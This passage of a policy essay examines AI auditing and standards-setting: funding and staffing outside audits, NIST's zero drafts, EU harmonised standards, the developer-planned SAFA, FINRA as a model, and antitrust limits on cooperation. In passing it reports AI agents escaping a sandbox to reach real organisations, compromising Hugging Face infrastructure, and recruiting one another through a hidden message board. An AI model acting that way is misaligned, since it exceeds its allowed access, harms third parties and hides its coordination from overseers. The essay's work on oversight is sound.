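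An insurer, a regulator or an industry-wide fund, rather than the developer, could pay for audits. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered. For AI, a levy of 0.1% on a developer with $5 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year, probably enough for a serious audit, but somebody other than the developer would also have to choose the auditor.

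Auditors could also leak secrets or lose control of a dangerous model. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes that nobody obtained sensitive information. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that, because of the incidents in outside test environments, it has asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. Working inside the developer reduces both risks because the model and the documents can stay there. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. However, the team cannot normally see the model's architecture, which might be relevant to a risk it is trying to assess.

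The shortage of people is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up. INPO sent about 20 people to inspect a single nuclear site. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, hiring specialist subcontractors and automating routine checks. The Hugging Face investigators' trouble with AI agents is a reason to be cautious about automation.

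Random sampling would help a small team. If METR's six people each read 50 randomly chosen records and found no violation, they could use the rule of three to estimate that less than about 1% of all records contain one, provided that they could recognise a violation. About 1,400 runs could still contain violations in a set as large as the one Anthropic reviewed in July. But a random sample is a much better basis for a conclusion than 300 records that the company picked, and the team can draw one only if it has access to the complete set.

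The last objection is that auditors have little to audit against. Brundage and colleagues accept that no sufficiently detailed criteria exist, and that current laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy without specifying much of what it must contain. They answer that auditors can begin by checking whether a company's own claims are true, which doesn't require an outside standard. This works only for precise claims, and many developers' claims about their safeguards are vague. An auditor could at least object to the vagueness before it matters. In the Midas Project's dispute with OpenAI, for example, an auditor inside the company could have asked what the ambiguous passage meant before the model's release, when OpenAI still had time to clarify it or add the safeguards.

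## Who drafts AI standards, public bodies or the developers themselves

An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised, but someone has to decide what developers should do. In the United States, NIST drafts standards using public comments, then hands the drafts to private standards organisations. European standards bodies write standards at the European Union's request. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. These drafters differ in how much they know about real failures and in who can overrule them.

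### NIST's zero drafts

Committees often take years to agree on the text of a voluntary consensus standard. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot to shorten this process by giving committees a nearly complete text, which it calls a zero draft. NIST proposes topics, asks the public which to tackle first, and publishes an outline of each. It then collects comments, writes a full draft, collects more comments and revises the draft. The comments go on the public record.

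NIST sends the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the main international subcommittee on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, experts from other countries can rewrite it, and NIST becomes one contributor among many.

For the pilot, NIST chose documentation and testing from a list of four topics. The other two were a map of AI terms and system designs, and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. NIST followed the public's priorities, tried not to duplicate existing projects, and wanted topics that were already well researched. Requiring existing research is sensible for a text meant to last, but it excludes the newest failures. Before July 2026, for example, there was little research on agents that recruit one another through a hidden message board.

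*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out what an organisation should publish about a dataset or a model. Its template for models has eight fields. NIST released the draft in July and took comments until 16 September.

| Field | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Enough to tell which model the document describes | Required |
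| Intended use | What the developer designed the model for | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Terms for using, sharing and changing the model | Optional |
| Design | Architecture, inputs and outputs | Optional |
| Training | Training data and methods | Optional |
| Evaluation | Test methods, results and analysis of risks | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, monitoring and handling of incidents | Optional |
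| Governance | The developer's practices over the model's lifetime | Recommended |

A developer could satisfy this basic template with a document that only identified the model and included no test results. But the template specifies where each kind of information goes, so if two developers publish test results, readers will find them in the same place.

Anyone may write a stricter version of the template, called a profile, which can add fields and make optional ones compulsory. The draft includes a more demanding default profile, but organisations can choose another. A large customer could write a profile for frontier models that required reporting of the number of test runs, the attempts allowed per task and the safeguards in place, and refuse to buy models that did not comply. Such a profile would help test designers more than the basic template.

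The template also covers less than NIST first considered. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), an early outline, narrowed the subject from whole AI systems to datasets and models. In the July draft, "model" means only the architecture and parameters, not the filters and other software around them. NIST says there is too little established practice for documenting whole systems.

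The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident support the objection, because ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model far less likely to compromise infrastructure, and a document about the model alone would omit that effect.

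NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a more general draft, a framework of concepts that leaves out detailed methods because they are changing too fast. It separates four terms that people often confuse. Evaluation is the general term for judging a system against stated criteria. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, for instance that a sandbox blocks every outside connection. Validation checks that it suits a particular use. Testing means measuring something by a repeatable procedure, as UK AISI did with its escape scenarios.

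These distinctions have practical value. Anthropic's agents reached real organisations from a sandbox that nobody had properly verified. But the framework alone does not give a laboratory enough detail to run a test. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for this draft. Its January guidance on automated testing, a separate project, is more specific.

### A frontier standard at INCITS

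INCITS, which receives NIST's drafts, is also writing a standard for frontier AI. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards organisations, announced the project in June in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) and invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join. The standard will be a framework for managing risks particular to the most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

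The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, is prominent in this project. ANSI's announcement quotes its executive director, Chris Meserole, who was also due to moderate a July conference session on the standard with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. So developers have a say in the public process as well as in the body they are planning for themselves.

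### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it has to show compliance some other way.

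In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write AI standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, consists mainly of experts sent by national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, found in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

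Companies do not vote on the finished standards. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The EU also pays for organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses to take part in European standards work. These organisations can comment and object but cannot vote.

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the committee missed the deadline. The first draft standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management. The same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on a standard that had done well in consultation. This saved time, but skipping the vote removed a stage at which a critic could object.

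The EU's rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, largely because companies still had no standards to follow. There is no evidence that anyone on the committee worked slowly on purpose, but regulated companies have a reason not to hurry if the law is postponed until the standards are ready. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

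These standards concern high-risk uses. For frontier models, the EU currently relies on its Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from industry and others. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find considerable ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. A sensible division would leave settled matters, such as vocabulary and record keeping, to the formal committees and give fast-moving test methods to a body that can revise them every few months. The body planned by three American developers could be quick enough, but it would have much weaker checks on its drafters.

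### The developers' own standards body

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

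The three companies had wanted the federal government to oversee the organisation. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they were going ahead without it. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

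Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises the planned tasks. SAFA would

- support outside organisations that test models before release,
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents,
- define how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, and
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

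All four are needed. The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members favoured this because they thought CAISI had too few resources.

The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but METR evaluates frontier developers, so Barnes would be advising on the qualifications for her own organisation's work. 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that some of those on the lists had not yet been approached.

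SAFA would also decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. According to 李, the planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round, although these developers could be included later if their models became more capable. Some people in the industry feared that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would have little part in writing its standards.

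### Meta's objections

White House officials presented the earlier plan for a national regulator to President Trump and several AI companies in mid-August. Soon afterwards, Trump telephoned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said he opposed the plan. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays a report by Politico, adds a second account of the call, in which Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change course but wanted any appointees to share the president's light-touch approach.

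*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early September the White House was choosing between a self-regulatory body funded by the companies it oversaw and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government got involved.

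On 15 September, Zuckerberg publicly argued that competition and liability already give every AI company enough reason to make its models safe (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Meta had, for example, delayed an AI agent to improve its security without asking anyone else to do the same.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works only if the victim can identify who caused the harm. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken into its systems until OpenAI told it. Competition has a similar weakness, because customers cannot reward the safer company if companies test their models in different ways. A common test would strengthen Zuckerberg's own argument.

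Meta did join the White House accord two weeks later. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the accord came from a conversation Zuckerberg had. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They may therefore have six sets of internal standards before SAFA publishes a common set. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to both efforts and could ask their auditors to use SAFA's standards once these exist.

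### FINRA without the regulator above it

The model for SAFA is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and watches the markets for manipulation (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

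| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Membership not settled |
| Who pays | Member firms | Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, usually after public comment | No government body |
| What happens to a firm that breaks them | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not set out |
| Where a firm can appeal | The SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |

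A brokerage firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, because the law requires membership, but a developer that SAFA expelled could keep selling its models. Customers or insurers might start requiring membership, as the nuclear plants' insurer in effect does for INPO, but this would take time and nobody has arranged it.

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and its board includes representatives of some of them, according to Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*. FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on the board. Its large membership also protects it from depending on any one firm. If every firm paid the same, one departure would cost FINRA about 0.03% of its membership income. If three developers shared SAFA's budget equally, one departure would cost SAFA a third of its budget, and its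 staff would know this when deciding whether one of the three had failed a test.

Another weakness of the comparison is that FINRA mostly regulates how brokers behave and rarely examines an investment product before it goes on sale, whereas SAFA's most important task would concern tests before release. FINRA's record is evidence that an industry-funded body can work under a government agency, but it offers little evidence about whether such a body could judge its funders' products without government oversight.

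### What the Frontier Model Forum already does

Developers already cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes recommended practices and coordinates research, but it can neither make members follow the practices nor check whether they do.

Under the information-sharing agreement of March 2025, the Forum's members can tell one another about ways around their models' safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous new capabilities. This information is valuable to test designers, but the agreement covers only members. Outsiders do not know how many reports members have exchanged or whether any report has changed a test.

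Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests only after OpenAI's public announcement in July 2026, although OpenAI may also have briefed other Forum members privately. If members had been required to report near misses to the Forum, Anthropic could have begun that review about two months earlier, when OpenAI's staff first saw the warning signs.

Once the companies had fixed the flaws, the Forum could send its members' reports to NIST and INCITS without names or usable attack methods. This would be quicker than waiting for SAFA because the Forum has the members, the agreement and a place in the INCITS project. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem and, according to 李, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution.

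### Does expertise lead to capture?

The argument that developers will capture AI standards has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers hold most of the expertise on how frontier models fail.
2. Nobody can draft a good standard without that expertise.
3. Therefore the drafts will favour established developers.

Developers hold most of the records, but they have less of an advantage in the skills needed to design a test. UK AISI wrote its own escape test and, after its accident in July, a test for attacks on outside software projects. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such government institutes are well placed to help write international standards because they have their own technical experts. But UK AISI needed the developers' models to run its tests, so its expertise depends partly on their cooperation.

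Drafting AI standards requires people who understand how AI systems fail, but not all of them have to write the text, and those who do need not have the power to approve it. Drug companies help write international testing guidelines, but only regulators adopt them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a similar division for AI. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that expertise within the frontier companies should inform the rules but objects to developers writing rules that bind them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set the standards using evidence from industry, government and independent researchers, and that it never be allowed to lower a standard it has set.

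The conclusion also depends on the assumption that developers would gain from a bad standard. They could gain from a weak standard because every developer could pass it without much work, and large developers could gain from an expensive one because it hurts smaller rivals. A required audit costing $1 million would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a developer with $5 billion and 5% from one with $20 million. Making a standard cheaper for small firms can also weaken it, so a better solution is to keep the test demanding and subsidise small firms that have to take it.

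Anthropic's draft federal bill is a useful test of the argument that developers write rules that create barriers to entry. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill follows a framework that covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic would therefore bind itself and exempt most smaller competitors, whereas a barrier to entry would burden those competitors.

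Other parts of the bill are more convenient for Anthropic. The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one of three specified causes. The bill gives more reason to fear weak rules than rules that shut out rivals, although it would be stricter than current federal law.

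Developers are also present almost everywhere that people draft standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine organisations or processes it takes part in, including SC 42, the Frontier Model Forum and a new foundation for turning standards into assessment criteria. Few universities or charities could send people to that many. Attendance does not establish influence, which a researcher would have to measure by comparing what each participant asked for with what changed in the text.

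Anyone can check NIST's drafts for signs of industry capture because the comments are public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents American business, praised the documentation outline for its balanced treatment of trade-offs and said that public documentation could benefit from more standardisation. NIST's July draft cites strong support for standard documentation, most notably from industry, and makes test results optional in the basic template. Making them optional could be a sign of capture, or it could be a reasonable choice for a template meant to suit both a small hospital and OpenAI. The case for capture would be much stronger if developers had asked for the optional field and most other commenters had opposed it.

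Companies can influence the rules without sitting on a committee, as Zuckerberg's call with Trump shows. A conversation with the president produces no draft for others to comment on. Companies can also capture a public drafting process, but outsiders are more likely to notice.

### Votes, comments and paid places

Companies with a stake in a standard can pack an open vote on it. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic conduit for wiring in its electrical code, which many American states adopt as law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the conduct of Allied, one of those makers, was not immune from antitrust law.

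ANSI's requirements for the organisations it accredits make this harder. On a committee writing a safety standard, no single interest group, such as producers or users, should normally hold more than a third of the seats. If a committee has 15 members and needs 10 votes to approve a text, five developers could not pass or block it alone, but they could block it with one ally. The limit's effect therefore depends largely on how the committee classifies its members. A cloud company that has invested in a developer may count as a user, and so may a consultancy that works for one. Members should have to declare such ties.

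Public comment brings in people who are not drafting the standard, but only after others have chosen its scope and structure. Commenters also cannot point out that a threshold is too lenient without knowing how often models fail. Drafters could help by publishing the evidence behind each threshold and answering the main objections in writing. ANSI already requires its accredited organisations to consider objections and reply to them, and SAFA could adopt the same rule from the start.

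Academics and charities often cannot afford the staff time to help draft standards. Paying 12 researchers for half their time, at a full-time cost of $200,000 each, would cost $1.2 million a year, about the price of one mid-level audit in Brundage and colleagues' proposal. The EU's support for consumer and worker organisations is a precedent. Developers could provide the money as long as somebody else chose the researchers. The researchers would also need confidential access to the relevant test results and incident reports, because otherwise they could object to a draft only in general terms.

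The most important safeguard for SAFA would be outside approval of its standards. CAISI has the technical knowledge but now seems too close to the White House to approve them alone. INCITS could review SAFA's test methods under ANSI's rules, though more slowly. SAFA could publish a method for immediate use but label it provisional until INCITS had voted, so that developers could move quickly without controlling the vote.

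### When rivals agree on rules

Competing developers also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses a private case can owe three times the damage it caused. Courts usually treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal regardless of any benefits, but judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

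An agreement between developers on how to count sandbox escapes should be fairly safe under antitrust law, because it helps customers compare products. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it limits what the companies sell. Good intentions may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

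Yet safety can suffer when rivals cannot coordinate. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a collective action problem in which each developer would prefer to be careful but fears that a less careful rival will beat it to market. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said soon afterwards that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, as Thomas reports. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel".

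Felstead (2025) takes a middle position, favouring joint safety testing, shared information and pooled resources, and examines changes to law and regulation that could protect such cooperation, including safe harbours. Felstead also recognises that developers could use cooperation to restrict output or divide up markets. A safe harbour should therefore name the permitted activities, such as exchanging incident reports and test methods, and exclude coordination on prices, customers and release dates. Developers that want to delay a release together should need separate, time-limited permission from the government, because a delay benefits the leading companies if it also stops others from catching up.

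Some antitrust protection already exists. A group of companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A 2004 law also limits the antitrust liability of standards organisations that tell the government about their work, but only if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. INCITS has such procedures. SAFA would need similar ones to qualify, and the law doesn't protect the companies that take part in a standards organisation.

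SAFA's power to accredit auditors could create antitrust risk even if SAFA never discussed prices or release dates. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone and wire connections to two Texas brokerage firms, without giving the firms a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the order. An auditor that SAFA rejected without explanation could make a similar complaint, and so could a small developer whose customers would buy only models that SAFA's auditors had approved. SAFA could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each refusal and letting an independent panel hear appeals.
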